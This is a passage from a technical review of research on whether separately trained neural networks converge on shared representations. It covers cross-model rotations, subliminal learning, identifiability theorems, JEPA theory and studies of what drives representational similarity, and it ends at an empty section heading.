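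Two further results suggest that the models share one common space, beyond resembling each other in pairs. Rotating from model A to model C through a third model, B, kept a median of 99% of the accuracy of rotating directly. If each rotation had relied on a different accidental resemblance, errors should have built up. When Cheng and colleagues used only the 256 directions in which each model's keys varied most, the rotation kept a median of 74% of its accuracy. The layers have well over a thousand units, so much of what transfers between models, though not all of it, lies in a small part of the space.

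Cheng and colleagues also identified facts that a recipient model stored but failed to recall. A key translated from another model by rotation recovered 18% of them, which suggests that some recall failures come from a poor key rather than missing knowledge.

The experiment tests a fairly narrow kind of agreement, because the recipient already stores the fact that Paris is the capital of France and the donor's key only has to identify France. The test also leaves out every fact that either model fails to recall, which probably favours well-known subjects that appear often in large collections of text. The result doesn't show that models could exchange arguments, plans or unfamiliar facts in the same way.

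It also provides little evidence that agreement grows with model size. With the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 as the recipient, a donor from the same family with 1.5 billion parameters succeeded 43% of the time, and one with 14 billion succeeded 37% of the time. The highest success rate, 46%, was between models from different families, GLM-4 and Llama 3.1.

All 12 models also read text in one direction, from left to right. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) compares such models with models that read in both directions. Reading direction predicted middle-layer similarity, as measured by CKA, better than company or training data did, but the mKNN results were inconclusive. A shared design may therefore explain some of the Stanford result.

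Other researchers have moved general concepts, rather than subjects, between models. *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, by Huang, Huang and colleagues, uses a linear map to connect the steering vectors of different language models. Steering vectors are directions that change a model's behaviour when added to its activity. A linear map has more freedom than a rotation, so this is weaker evidence of a shared shape.

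### A trait that passes only between matching models

In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues reported a much more limited kind of transfer, which they called subliminal learning. They gave a language model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any sequence that referred to the trait, then trained a second model on the rest. The second model also acquired the trait, but only if the two models had the same starting point or closely matched ones.

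Their explanation is that training on the first model's outputs pulls the second model's weights towards the first model's. If both began with the same weights, the change that made the first model prefer owls would do the same to the second, and training it to imitate the first model's numbers moves it in that direction. If they began with different weights, the same change has no particular connection to owls.

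The Stanford experiment used a rotation to convert one model's coordinates into another's, but the numbers in the subliminal learning experiment came with no such conversion. The BERT-based embedding models, whose vectors match without translation, fit the same pattern. If separately trained models had converged on storing the same things in the same places, the fondness for owls should have passed between all of them. The models in the Stanford experiment share the arrangement of subjects relative to one another, and a network can use another's version of that arrangement only after a map accounts for their different coordinates.

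## The arguments that convergence should happen

Rotations carried facts between language models about as well as more flexible maps did. This suggests that separately trained networks arrange their inputs in nearly the same way, but it doesn't explain why they should. Huh and colleagues look for the reason in how training works. Most networks train by searching for

f* = the f in F that minimises (average of L(f, x) over the data) + R(f)

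Here F is the set of functions that the network can compute with some choice of weights, L(f, x) is its error on example x, and R(f) is an optional penalty on complicated solutions. A common penalty is weight decay, which keeps the weights small. Huh and colleagues argue that each part of this formula pushes networks towards similar representations.

### Three pressures

The data and the objective give the first argument, which has three premises:

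1. Every example and every task rules out some representations.
2. Fewer representations are therefore good enough for many tasks than for a few of them.
3. Developers train newer networks on more data and more tasks.

If all three hold, newer networks have fewer possible solutions. Huh and colleagues point out that some objectives contain many tasks. Predicting the next word of any text, for example, requires some grammar, geography and arithmetic.

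Even if the premises are true, having fewer solutions doesn't make them more alike. For example, nineteen whole numbers, from −9 to 9, have squares below 100. Only two of them have a square of 81, but those two, −9 and 9, are the furthest apart. Extra tasks also can't rule out changes that leave every output the same, such as rotating a layer's activity and adjusting the next layer's weights to match. The second premise compares a set of tasks with a larger set that includes it, but an image classifier and a language model have different tasks.

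The argument from size assumes that each standard objective has a best possible representation. A larger network can compute more functions, so it is more likely to be able to come close to that representation. If the best representations are similar across objectives, large networks trained on different objectives should learn similar representations.

But a larger network can also compute more functions that fit the data equally well, so the argument works only if the best representation is unique. The evidence is mixed. Huh and colleagues cite a finding by Kornblith and colleagues that larger networks agreed more on a small image classification task. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) compares 45 language, vision and combined models by the directions in a layer that most increase the score of each possible output. Among language models from different families,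 agreement on how these directions are arranged rose with size up to about one billion parameters and then levelled off. The levelling off could mean that larger models had reached their shared optimum, but then their agreement should be close to perfect.

Huh and colleagues' third argument is based on neural networks' tendency to find simple functions among the many that fit the training data, even without an explicit penalty for complexity. If this tendency gets stronger with size, large networks should arrive at solutions from the same small set of simple ones.

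In this argument, simplicity is mostly a property of the function from inputs to outputs. Two networks can compute the same simple function in very different ways, so the argument needs a further reason to expect their intermediate steps to match.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes a pixel's position and its distance from the centre and returns the pixel's colour. Running it on every pixel produces the whole picture. Each internal neuron also has an activity value at every pixel, so researchers can draw its activity as a picture and see how the network builds up the result.

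One network, which draws a skull, evolved in the Picbreeder experiment. The search that produced it had no fixed target and could change both its weights and its connections. Kumar and colleagues converted it to an ordinary layered network that computes exactly the same thing. They also used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, to train another network to produce the same skull. SGD repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error on small batches of examples.

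The networks' outputs matched, but the pictures their neurons produced were very different. Kumar and colleagues call the SGD network's representation fractured, because information about one concept is split into separate pieces that do the same job in different places, and entangled, because parts that should be independent affect each other, as if changing the hair colour in a portrait also changed the leaves in the background. The evolved network came much closer to having one part for each property. Kumar and colleagues found it much easier to change one concept at a time in networks of this kind by varying individual weights.

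This is good evidence that identical outputs don't guarantee similar representations. It also counts against the argument from simplicity, since standard training found a tangled solution even though a tidier one existed. It is much weaker evidence against convergence, because the two networks came from different search methods, and networks that all train with SGD could be tangled in similar ways. The networks are also tiny compared with a language model, and Kumar and colleagues present their view of large models as a hypothesis.

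### Similarity as a measure of co-occurrence

In addition to the three pressures toward convergence, Huh and colleagues propose what networks would converge on. They derive this for a simplified world made up of a sequence of separate events, where each event has its own distinct observation in every modality, such as one photograph or one word.

A contrastive learner is a network trained to distinguish pairs of observations that occur close together in time from random pairs. Let P(a, b) be the probability that a pair of nearby observations is a and b, and P(a) the probability of observing a. If a fraction q of the training pairs are nearby and the rest are random, the learner receives (a, b) as a nearby pair with probability q P(a, b) and as a random pair with probability (1 − q) P(a) P(b).

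The learner scores each pair by the dot product of its two vectors. Its error is lowest when this score equals the logarithm of the odds that the pair is a nearby one:

f(a) · f(b) = log [q P(a, b) / ((1 − q) P(a) P(b))]
= log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + log [q / (1 − q)]

The first part of the last line is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of a and b. It is positive if they occur together more often than expected by chance and negative if less often. The second part is the same for every pair. So after ideal training, the similarity between the vectors for a and b is the PMI of a and b plus a constant. With InfoNCE, another common contrastive objective, the added term could depend on a. But the dot product and the PMI are both unchanged when a and b are swapped, so this term must also be the same for every observation.

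Suppose the world contains only rain and sunshine, each half the time, and that consecutive moments usually have the same weather:

| Nearby pair | Probability | Probability by chance | Ratio | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain and rain | 0.4 | 0.25 | 1.6 | 0.47 |
| Sunshine and sunshine | 0.4 | 0.25 | 1.6 | 0.47 |
| Rain, then sunshine | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.4 | −0.92 |
| Sunshine, then rain | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.4 | −0.92 |

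Photographs of rain and sunshine have these probabilities, and so do the words "rain" and "sunshine" if a writer notes the weather at the same moments. A learner trained only on the photographs and one trained only on the words therefore end up with the same similarities.

Whether suitable vectors exist depends on the constant. With equal numbers of nearby and random pairs, the constant is zero, and no two vectors have exactly the required similarities. With five nearby pairs for every two random ones, the constant is log 2.5, or 0.92. The similarities are then 1.39 for the same weather and 0 for different weather, which two perpendicular vectors of length 1.18 satisfy. Huh and colleagues prove that a suitable constant exists whenever the probabilities in the world are smooth enough.

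### When one word covers both events

Now suppose the writer uses the word "weather" for both rain and sunshine. Every nearby pair is then "weather" and "weather", with a probability of 1, the same as expected by chance, so the PMI is log 1, or 0. The photographs still distinguish rain from sunshine, but no learner, whatever its size or training time, could recover the difference from the text.

Merging events also distorts their relations with other events. Suppose rain and sunshine are equally common, and rain occurs near umbrellas twice as often as chance predicts and sunshine half as often. If the two are merged into "weather", it occurs near umbrellas 1.25 times as often as chance predicts. Its PMI with umbrellas is 0.22, compared with 0.69 for rain and −0.69 for sunshine.

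Synonyms don't cause this problem. If the writer picks "sunny" or "sunshine" at random each time, each word is half as common. The pair "sunny" and "sunshine" has a probability of 0.1, while 0.25 × 0.25 would be expected by chance, so the ratio is still 1.6. The learner should give the two words the same vector.

The modalities must record events equally often as well as keep them distinct. If the writer notes mostly rain, the probabilities might be 0.7 for two mentions of rain, 0.1 for two of sunshine and 0.1 for each mixed pair. The PMI is then 0.09 for rain with rain and 0.92 for sunshine with sunshine, compared with 0.47 for both in the photographs. Real photographers and writers choose different things to record, so the equal-frequency assumption probably fails even where words describe events precisely.

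Because of losses like the one caused by "weather," Huh and colleagues make a weaker version of their claim, in which the amount of shared information limits how closely networks can agree.

### The colour study

Huh and colleagues tested this idea with their three maps of colour, which all roughly matched CIELAB. To make the map from photographs, they sampled 300,000 pairs of pixels, at most four pixels apart, and sorted the colours into a grid, counting each cell as a separate event. They computed the PMI of every pair of colours, treated low PMI as a large distance, and looked for the three-dimensional layout that best fitted these distances.

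For the two maps from text, they put each colour word into three simple sentences and averaged the vectors that a language model gave those sentences. One map used a model trained with a contrastive objective, and the other used a model trained to fill in missing words. They then rotated, shifted and rescaled each map to fit CIELAB as closely as possible.

The match suggests that photographs and text share some statistical structure. It isn't evidence that a vision network learns this structure, because Huh and colleagues computed the photograph layout directly from counts. Colour is also an easy case, because neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same surface, so similar shades often occur together. Any method that puts similar shades close together will produce a recognisable map. Agreement about 20 colours in three dimensions is weak evidence that networks would agree about things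 as complicated as animals or professions.

### Different contrastive objectives

Even in the simplified world, the result depends on the objective. Another contrastive objective, the spectral one, makes the similarities equal the ratio itself instead of its logarithm. In the weather example, these similarities are 1.6 and 0.4, whereas the first learner's are 0.47 and −0.92, plus a constant.

Shi and colleagues prove what follows for an idealised family of worlds. With enough data, a learner trained with InfoNCE and one trained with the spectral objective come to agree on the order of all distances, but not on their sizes. If the squared distance between two inputs is D for the InfoNCE learner, it is

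2(1 − e^(−D/2t))

for the spectral learner, where t is a constant that sets how strongly similar events occur together. When t is 0.5, squared distances of 1 and 2 become 1.26 and 1.73. The order is the same, but the larger distance is now only 1.37 times the smaller one.

In simulations of this model, Shi and colleagues checked whether 96 pairs of learners put the distances among eight inputs in the same order. No pair agreed exactly with up to about 270 million training examples, but 94 pairs did with about 17 billion. Even then, the sizes of the distances differed. This may explain why networks could share neighbours but not distances. It doesn't explain the gap between real vision and language networks, because Shi and colleagues had found that those also disagree about the order.

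Bangachev and colleagues give another explanation for the same pattern. They model a network's vector for an input X as

f(X) = A(Z(X) ⊙ M) + η

Z(X) is a list of ones and zeros that records which attributes X has, such as "furry" or "has wheels", and it is the same for every network. M is how strongly the network represents each attribute, A gives each attribute a direction, η is noise, and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. If the noise is small and the attributes' directions are nearly at right angles, inputs that share many attributes will be close together in every network. The distances can still differ between networks, because M, A and the noise differ.

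An input's noise should be larger when training data for it is scarce. Bangachev and colleagues found that language models and text embedding models agreed more about common words than rare ones, roughly as expected if noise shrinks with the square root of a word's frequency. However, their model assumes that every network uses the same attributes, so it can explain which parts of the representations agree, but not why separately trained networks would find the same attributes.

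### What equal outputs determine

A different kind of theory concerns how much a network's outputs determine its representation. A representation is identifiable if any two networks with the same outputs must have the same representation, up to a stated kind of transformation.

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved such a result for networks that choose among possible outputs using this formula:

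p(y | x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x) · g(y′)), summed over all possible outputs y′

Here f(x) is the network's last layer of activity for input x, and g(y) is a vector for the output y. Image classifiers, BERT and GPT-2 all fit this description. If two such networks give every output the same probability for every input, the proof goes as follows:

1. Take any input x and any two outputs, such as "Berlin" and "Paris", and divide one probability by the other. The sums cancel.
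2. Take the logarithm. The result is (g(Berlin) − g(Paris)) · f(x), which must have the same value in both networks. If both make "Berlin" four times as likely as "Paris", the value is log 4, or 1.39.
3. If f(x) has M units, repeat this for M pairs of outputs. This gives M equations that connect f(x) in one network to f(x) in the other.
4. If the equations are independent in both networks, solve them. The answer is f′(x) = A f(x), where A is an invertible matrix that is the same for every input.

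The independence condition requires at least M + 1 possible outputs. A classifier with 1,000 labels can satisfy it only if its last layer has at most 999 units. GPT-2 has about 50,000 possible output tokens, far more than the number of units in its layers.

Roeder and colleagues also found in experiments that separately trained networks came closer to being linear transformations of each other with more data, larger networks and longer training. This is some of the clearest support for the idea that better networks have more similar representations. But the theorem covers only networks with the same inputs and outputs, so it doesn't apply to a vision model and a language model. Two networks related by an invertible linear map can also have different distances and nearest neighbours, because the map can stretch some directions much more than others.

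### Nearly equal outputs

Real networks never have exactly equal outputs, and a small difference can matter a lot. Suppose two image classifiers have two units in their last layer and four labels. Their vectors for photographs of each kind are:

| Photograph | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | (10, 0) | (10, 0) |
| Dog | (0, 10) | (−10, 0) |
| Car | (−10, 0) | (0, 10) |
| Lorry | (0, −10) | (0, −10) |

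Each label's vector has length 1 and points the same way as the vectors for the photographs it describes. The correct label then scores 10, the labels at right angles to it score 0, and the label pointing the opposite way scores −10. Both networks give the correct label a probability of 99.99%.

No linear map can turn network A's representation into network B's. The vectors for cats and cars point in opposite directions in A, and a linear map would keep them opposite, but they are at right angles in B. The relative distances also differ, because a cat is closer to a dog than to a car in A, but closer to a car in B.

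This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the outputs differ slightly. For a photograph of a cat, network A gives "dog" a probability of about 0.005%, and network B gives it about 0.0000002%. The theorem's proof uses the logarithms of these probabilities, which are far apart even though both probabilities are close to zero. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) uses the same effect in a proof. As a scale factor in its construction grows, the probability of the most likely label approaches 1 and the difference between the two constructed networks' outputs approaches zero.

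The example is most relevant to classifiers that are nearly always certain. Language models usually spread their predictions over many plausible next words, so matching outputs should constrain their representations more. But a network that matches well on likely words still has some freedom in how it represents unlikely ones.

### How training chooses among equal solutions

Identifiability theory allows any invertible linear map between two networks, but in practice much more limited maps often work. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, a rotation used to transfer steering directions from one language model to another achieved 92% of the effect of an unrestricted linear map. Something other than the outputs must be limiting which maps occur, and one candidate is the training procedure.

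Shi and colleagues studied this in a linear autoencoder, which multiplies its input by one matrix to get a hidden representation, then multiplies that representation by a second matrix to reconstruct the input. Suppose it has two hidden units, each encoding one of two unrelated properties of the input. Each unit multiplies the value of its property by e, and the output layer multiplies the result by w. The reconstruction is perfect if ew = 1, so e = 2 with w = 0.5 works as well as e = 1 with w = 1.

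If training changes the weights in infinitely small steps, using all the data each time, e² − w² stays constant. A unit that starts with e = 1 and w = 0 ends with e at about 1.27, and one that starts with e = 0 and w = 1 ends with e at about 0.79. In one run, the first unit might start the first way and the second unit the other way, with the reverse in another run. Two inputs that differ by 1 in the first property are then 1.27 apart in one run and 0.79 apart in the other. More data can't correct this, because the difference comes from the starting weights.

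Weight decay removes the difference by favouring small weights. Among solutions with the same product, e² + w² is smallest when e and w are equal, so both runs end with nearly the same values.

The simulations supported this. Without weight decay, none of 48 pairs of runs met the researchers' standard for matching neighbours, distances or CKA at any sample size, and none of 500 pairs met it with unlimited data. With weight decay, or with very small starting weights, pairs agreed reliably from about 4,000 examples. Results were more mixed for networks trained on small photographs. With weight decay, all 96 pairs of runs agreed on both distances and neighbours at 250,000 images, but all 96 pairs also agreed on neighbours without it, contrary to the prediction. So the training procedure can determine whether distances agree, but the theory from the linear case seems to overstate the procedure's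 effect on neighbours.

Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, found that SGD can do the selecting without weight decay. Their networks are stacks of matrices, placed between fixed matrices that stand for the rest of the network:

output = M_O W_D … W₁ M_I x

Training adjusts only the W matrices. Two networks can differ in width, depth and fixed matrices. They can also receive different versions of the data, as long as an invertible matrix turns one version into the other. Both must predict the same labels, which are a linear function of the input plus random noise.

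Almost all the solutions with the lowest error have representations that don't match, because inserting an invertible matrix and its inverse between two layers leaves the output unchanged. But SGD takes finite steps on small, random batches, which earlier work had shown is roughly equivalent to adding a small penalty on the size of the gradients, which determine how far each step moves the weights.

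Scaling up one layer by s and scaling down the next by s leaves the output unchanged, but it changes this penalty because it divides the first layer's squared gradient by s² and multiplies the second's by s². If the squared gradients start at 16 and 1, their total is 17. The total is smallest when s² is 4, which makes both squared gradients 4 and the total 8. Ziyin and Chuang apply the same reasoning to general invertible matrices to prove that, at the lowest penalty, every layer in one network has the same similarity matrix as every layer in the other, apart from an overall scale.

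They conclude that none of the mechanisms other researchers had proposed causes the agreement in this model. They are right about tasks and size, because the networks are trained on one task and only need to be wide enough for it. The simplicity argument is closer to their explanation than they suggest, because both rely on implicit biases of the training method. In this model, though, SGD is biased toward small gradients, and simplicity can't distinguish the solutions because they all compute equally simple functions.

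The theorem is striking, but it covers only linear networks, which can't learn most of what makes language and vision models useful. Ziyin and Chuang also identify at least six ways the result can fail, and agreement fails if the errors that remain after training depend on the input, as they usually do in practice. The theorem also requires an invertible matrix that connects the two versions of the data. No such matrix connects photographs to captions, so this requirement has the same weakness as Huh and colleagues' assumption of distinct observations.

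### A theorem for joint-embedding networks

In October 2026, Balestriero and LeCun published a theorem about joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs) that covers any number of modalities. JEPAs learn to give similar vectors to two related inputs, called a positive pair. An additional term in the objective prevents the network from giving every input the same vector.

The theorem assumes that:

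- the world has a finite number of states, and each modality gives every state a distinct observation;
- all modalities use the same positive pairs, meaning that they connect the same states with the same probabilities;
- every network reaches the best possible solution for unlimited data;
- this best solution is unique up to a rotation.

The conclusion is that all the networks learn the same representation of the world, though each network's version may be rotated differently. This follows because each state has its own observation, so replacing observations with the states they describe changes only the labels. The networks are therefore all solving the same problem, so they reach the same solution.

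Balestriero and LeCun prove the uniqueness assumption for JEPAs whose units must be uncorrelated, with mean 0 and variance 1, provided that the positive pairs favour one set of directions clearly enough over the next. In the weather example, if the positive pairs have the probabilities in the table, a network with one unit gives rain the value 1 and sunshine −1, or the reverse. A network that receives the words does the same, so the two networks can differ only in sign.

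A second theorem limits how much the representations can differ when the modalities have different positive pairs. The limit grows with the difference between the tables of pairs and shrinks as the gap between the last direction kept and the next one widens. In 300 randomly generated small worlds, the actual difference never exceeded 18% of the limit.

The theorem's conclusion depends mostly on the assumption that both networks learn from the same positive pairs, which are examples of things that belong together. Networks that share these pairs will agree, but the theorem doesn't explain why photographs and text should produce the same pairs.

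### Why next-token prediction would agree slowly

Most vision and language networks don't train on such pairs. Balestriero and LeCun call a pair a good view if it contains two separate observations of one scene, such as two captions of the same photograph. They call it a bad view if it contains two altered copies of one observation, such as two crops of a photograph or two copies of a sentence with different words hidden.

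Two altered copies of one caption share its wording as well as its scene, unlike captions by different people, so a network can match the copies partly by recognising the wording. Balestriero and LeCun prove that if the copies preserve some feature of the wording more reliably than a feature of the scene, the network will use part of its vector to represent the wording. No rotation can match this part with a vision network's representation.

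They also show that next-token prediction, the usual way to train language models, has a similar form. In the notation of Roeder and colleagues, the error on the correct next token y after the text x is

−f(x) · g(y) + log Σ exp(f(x) · g(y′))

The first term brings the text's vector closer to the vector of its next token, as a JEPA does with a positive pair. The second keeps the texts from all getting the same vector. Here the positive pair is the beginning of a document and its continuation, which share an author and a style as well as a subject.

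Texts that often precede the same token also become indirectly connected. But one token rarely identifies a scene. Many descriptions of a beach are followed by "sand" at some point, but many unrelated texts are followed by "the". Connecting all the descriptions of one scene therefore takes a very large amount of text, which would explain why language models seem to need large scale to agree with vision models. Balestriero and LeCun call this explanation heuristic because their theorems assume that a single network processes both members of a pair, which isn't the case in next-token prediction.

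They tested it by training text networks of the same design on the captions of about 29,000 photographs, each with five captions by different people. They then compared each text network with an image network trained separately on the photographs:

| Training of the text network | mKNN with the image network | Share of the vector that the scene explains |
|---|---|---|
| Good views (different captions of a photograph) | 0.062 | 0.80 |
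| Bad views (altered copies of one caption) | 0.047 | 0.66 |
| Next-token prediction | 0.042 | 0.61 |

An untrained text network scored 0.010, the chance level. Balestriero and LeCun also gave the next-token network two captions of the same photograph joined together, but its score rose only to 0.043. How the objective used the two captions therefore mattered more than giving the network both.

A test with video supports the idea that networks agree when they learn from similar pairs. Each clip has many frames and 20 captions, so both the image and the text networks could use good views. Their agreement score was 0.067 when both did, 0.059 when only the text network did, 0.043 when only the image network did and 0.039 when neither did. DINOv2, which learned from crops of photographs, agreed more with an image network trained on crops (0.144) than with one trained on different frames (0.132).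 So good views do not always increase agreement with a network that learned from bad ones.

On a much larger collection of web texts, the good-view network matched DINOv2 about as well after 21.6 million samples (0.109) as a next-token network of the same size did after 900 million (0.111). With 900 million samples, it scored 0.184, higher than much larger language models. It also led them on CKA (0.51, against 0.42 for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5), so its lead does not depend on measuring nearest neighbours.

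The agreement was strongest along the directions in which the representations varied most. In the caption experiment, after the rotation that best aligned the two networks, their values correlated at 0.70 along the direction in which the text vectors varied most, but at only about 0.1 by the sixtieth direction. Herbst and colleagues similarly found that vision and language models still agreed after the number of dimensions was greatly reduced. Balestriero and LeCun's theory predicts this pattern, because positive pairs determine the leading directions most clearly, but they acknowledge that noise in the minor directions would also produce it.

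These experiments are strong evidence that the objective affects agreement, because the text networks being compared received the same texts. They are weaker evidence for the theorem. Balestriero and LeCun concede that none of their experiments meets all its assumptions, and most of their image networks learned from crops.

The source of the good views also matters. In the web collection, each photograph had one text from its original page and two captions written by an image-captioning model. That model contains CLIP's image network, so some information about how pictures relate to words reached the text network through the captions. When Balestriero and LeCun replaced the two captions with a paraphrase written by a text-only model, the score against DINOv2 fell from 0.107 to 0.060.

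## What the shared structure reflects

Balestriero and LeCun's theorem leaves open why photographs and text would supply the same pairs of related observations. One possible reason is the world, since cameras and writers record the same events. Networks may also agree because they learned from the same web pages, because their designs are alike, or because researchers train them in similar ways on material that people made for other people. Each of these would leave different traces if it were the main cause:

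| Main cause | What to expect |
|---|---|
| The world | Agreement survives changes of data, design and modality, and is highest where networks are right |
| Overlapping training data | Agreement falls as networks share fewer examples |
| Similar architecture | Networks agree about as much before training as after it |
| Similar methods and human-made data | Agreement follows the training objective, and is weaker on data that human senses did not shape |

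### Changing one thing at a time

Most comparisons use existing networks, whose data, designs and objectives all vary together. In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) instead trained pairs of networks with the same design and varied the share of training examples the two had in common, from none to all. They tested small image classifiers, small language models and networks that compress and rebuild images. In nearly every setting, CKA was higher when the two networks had more training examples in common.

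To vary the task while keeping the data fixed, they made one set of images, each combining a shape, a digit and a colour, and trained every network on it. In one pair, the first network learned to name the shape and the second to name the digit. In other pairs, each network named two properties, with one in common, and in the last pair both named all three. CKA between the paired networks rose as their labels overlapped more.

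Li and colleagues compared the two causes by mutual information, which here measures how well the degree of overlap predicts the CKA score. It was 0.360 for data, 0.566 for tasks and 0.747 when both varied together. These figures are weak evidence that tasks matter more than data, because they reflect how predictable each cause's effects are, not how large they are, and the task figure comes from a different set of images. The experiments are good evidence that either cause can raise agreement without the other. On two sets of photographs, however, classifiers with fewer categories in common agreed more on ordinary test images.

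Networks can develop similar representations without training on the same examples, however. Li and colleagues cite earlier work that found this in networks trained on separate collections of faces. The collections came from the same kind of source, so the similarity could reflect the faces themselves, the way people photograph them, or both.

Large networks cost too much to train in controlled pairs. Ciernik, Linhardt and colleagues (2024) compared 64 existing vision networks on 23 image datasets in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*. They calculated CKA for every pair of networks on each dataset, then checked whether the pairs that scored highest on one dataset also scored highest on others. The correlation between datasets averaged 0.76.

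The training objective made the clearest difference, while architecture and size mattered much less. Networks that learned to match images to captions had the most similar representations, whatever their design. Networks that learned from images alone were less similar to one another, but their similarity scores were the most consistent from one image collection to another. Scores were least consistent for networks trained on labelled images, especially when those networks were compared with caption-trained ones.

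This is some evidence that the objective matters more than the data, but some objectives were used only with certain datasets, which makes their effects hard to separate. For example, only networks trained on captions had learned from the largest datasets, and every network trained on the larger version of ImageNet had learned from labels. Mahner and colleagues compared 162 image networks by a different method and found no single factor that accounted for what the networks shared.

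If the world were the main cause of the shared structure, accurate networks should have similar representations wherever they are accurate. They did on image collections that show one kind of thing, such as flowers. But on ImageNet, which shows many kinds of things, many pairs of networks were both accurate and dissimilar. Ciernik and colleagues suggest that varied photographs contain more clues, such as the background, so networks can succeed in different ways.

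Ramidi and Scharp point out that networks could share a structure that comes from human senses and interests, an influence that is hard to remove from any such comparison. Cameras record the wavelengths that human eyes detect, usually from about eye level, and the standard way of compressing photographs discards details that people rarely notice. Engineers fit sound recordings to human ears in the same way. The comparison of models on galaxies is only a partial check, because few of those models had learned from much astronomy data. The models of molecules and materials provide a better check, since many of them learned from the positions of atoms, and their agreement can't come from eyes or ears. Even among these models, agreement was much weaker between those that received different kinds of input.

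### Networks that have learned nothing

Researchers can find out how much agreement comes from architecture by comparing networks that still have their random starting weights. Usama and Chang reported in *Convergence Without Understanding* (May 2026) that untrained language models agree with each other more than trained ones do.

Usama and Chang studied 16 language models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The models answered 800 problems covering school mathematics, science questions, questions that invite a popular misconception, and everyday situations to complete. For the 14 models with up to 14 billion parameters, the researchers compared the activity at the last token of each problem. The average CKA was 0.864 between untrained versions and 0.612 between trained ones. The overlap of nearest neighbours was also higher before training (0.592) than after it (0.435).

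Usama and Chang conclude that transformers start out similar and that training drives them apart. They think the remaining agreement comes from shared architecture and shared data and is not evidence of a common model of reality. The divergence they report counts against a simple version of the platonic hypothesis, in which agreement always rises with ability. Under that version, untrained networks should agree least because they have no ability.

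But untrained networks still respond to their inputs, and random weights tend to keep similar inputs similar. Take three sentences:

- "The bank raised its rates."
- "The bank raised its walls."
- "Lenders now charge more for loans."

Two untrained networks would probably both place the first two sentences close together, because those sentences share most of their words. Training should move the first sentence closer to the third, and two trained networks may move it by different amounts. The trained networks could therefore agree less than the untrained ones, but their agreement would be based on what the sentences mean.

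Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, measured this effect in image networks. They compared two ResNets whose weights they had scrambled with random noise, and two that had learned from photographs, one of which had received further training on a similar set. In the first layer, CKA was 0.99 for the scrambled pair and 0.95 for the trained pair. They then removed the part of each similarity matrix that the similarity of the raw images could predict:

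corrected K = K − αK₀

K₀ is the similarity matrix of the images themselves, and α is the number that minimizes the remainder. After this correction, CKA was 0.43 for the scrambled networks and 0.72 for the trained ones, so the order reversed.

Usama and Chang obtained their result without the correction, which might not reverse it. The example from Cui and colleagues used 20 images and an early layer. In a larger test, their corrected measure reliably distinguished trained pairs from scrambled ones in the first four blocks of the network, but hardly at all in the last four. Still, the example is a good reason not to treat the difference between trained and untrained scores as the amount that networks have learned, or failed to learn, in common.

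How much architecture matters also depends on the networks' input. The first layers of image networks change little in training. According to *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?* (2024), CKA between a first layer before and after training can be almost 1. The paper also describes a 2020 experiment by Hermann and Lampinen, in which trained networks resembled untrained ones more than they resembled networks trained on another task. We would expect this if the task affects the outcome of training more than the starting point does.

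Architecture explains agreement between vision and language networks much less well. A photograph and its caption have no pixels or words in common, so untrained networks have no shared input similarity to preserve. In Balestriero and LeCun's experiment, an untrained text network agreed with an image network no more than expected by chance, so trained vision and language networks must have learned whatever they share.

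### Agreement on problems that the models fail

Usama and Chang also sorted the problems by how many of the 14 models solved them. The average CKA was 0.897 on the 201 problems that at most four models solved and 0.830 on the 224 that at least ten solved. The gap was about the same when they included the models with 70 and 72 billion parameters (0.901 and 0.839). Among four models that had not been trained to follow instructions, CKA was 0.962 on the hardest problems and 0.827 on the easiest.

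Usama and Chang argue that if networks were approaching a common model of reality, they should agree most where they get reality right. Their results depend on the subject. CKA was higher on hard questions than on easy ones by 0.110 for science and 0.084 for popular misconceptions, but by only 0.007 for everyday situations. In mathematics, it was higher on easy problems (0.89) than on hard ones (0.76). Usama and Chang suggest that there are few correct ways to do arithmetic, so models that succeed must work alike, but they acknowledge that they proposed this explanation after seeing the result.

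They propose that attention causes the main pattern. On hard problems, the models spread their attention more evenly over the text, which may make the heads of different models gather similar mixtures of information. In six models, attention was more spread out on problems that fewer models solved (correlations of −0.41 to −0.48 with the number of models that succeeded). This evidence is only correlational, since no experiment changed the attention to test whether agreement between the models changed too.

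A model can also represent a question well without being able to answer it. Its activity at the end of a difficult chemistry question may encode that the question concerns acids and needs a numerical answer. All the models could encode this similarly even if none of them can work out the number. High agreement on failed problems is therefore compatible with a shared and fairly accurate representation of the questions, but it does undermine the use of agreement as a sign of success. Similarly, the models of materials had high agreement on unfamiliar structures for which nearly all of them made poor predictions.

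Usama and Chang then divided each model's layers at the point where a linear probe could first predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. CKA was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. They interpret this as evidence that the models process a problem in similar ways and then compute the answer differently. The size of the drop seems to depend on how they divided the layers, because elsewhere the paper reports a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers. The last layers also prepare a model's next word, so some of the difference may come from style, such as one model starting its reply with "The" and another with a number.

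Usama and Chang say that their results limit the hypothesis without refuting it, which is fair. They give strong evidence that a high raw CKA between language models is a poor indicator of a shared model of the world. Their evidence that no such model exists is much weaker, because they compared trained networks with untrained ones and did not test whether agreement grows with ability after correcting for what the inputs have in common.

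### Models that make the same mistakes

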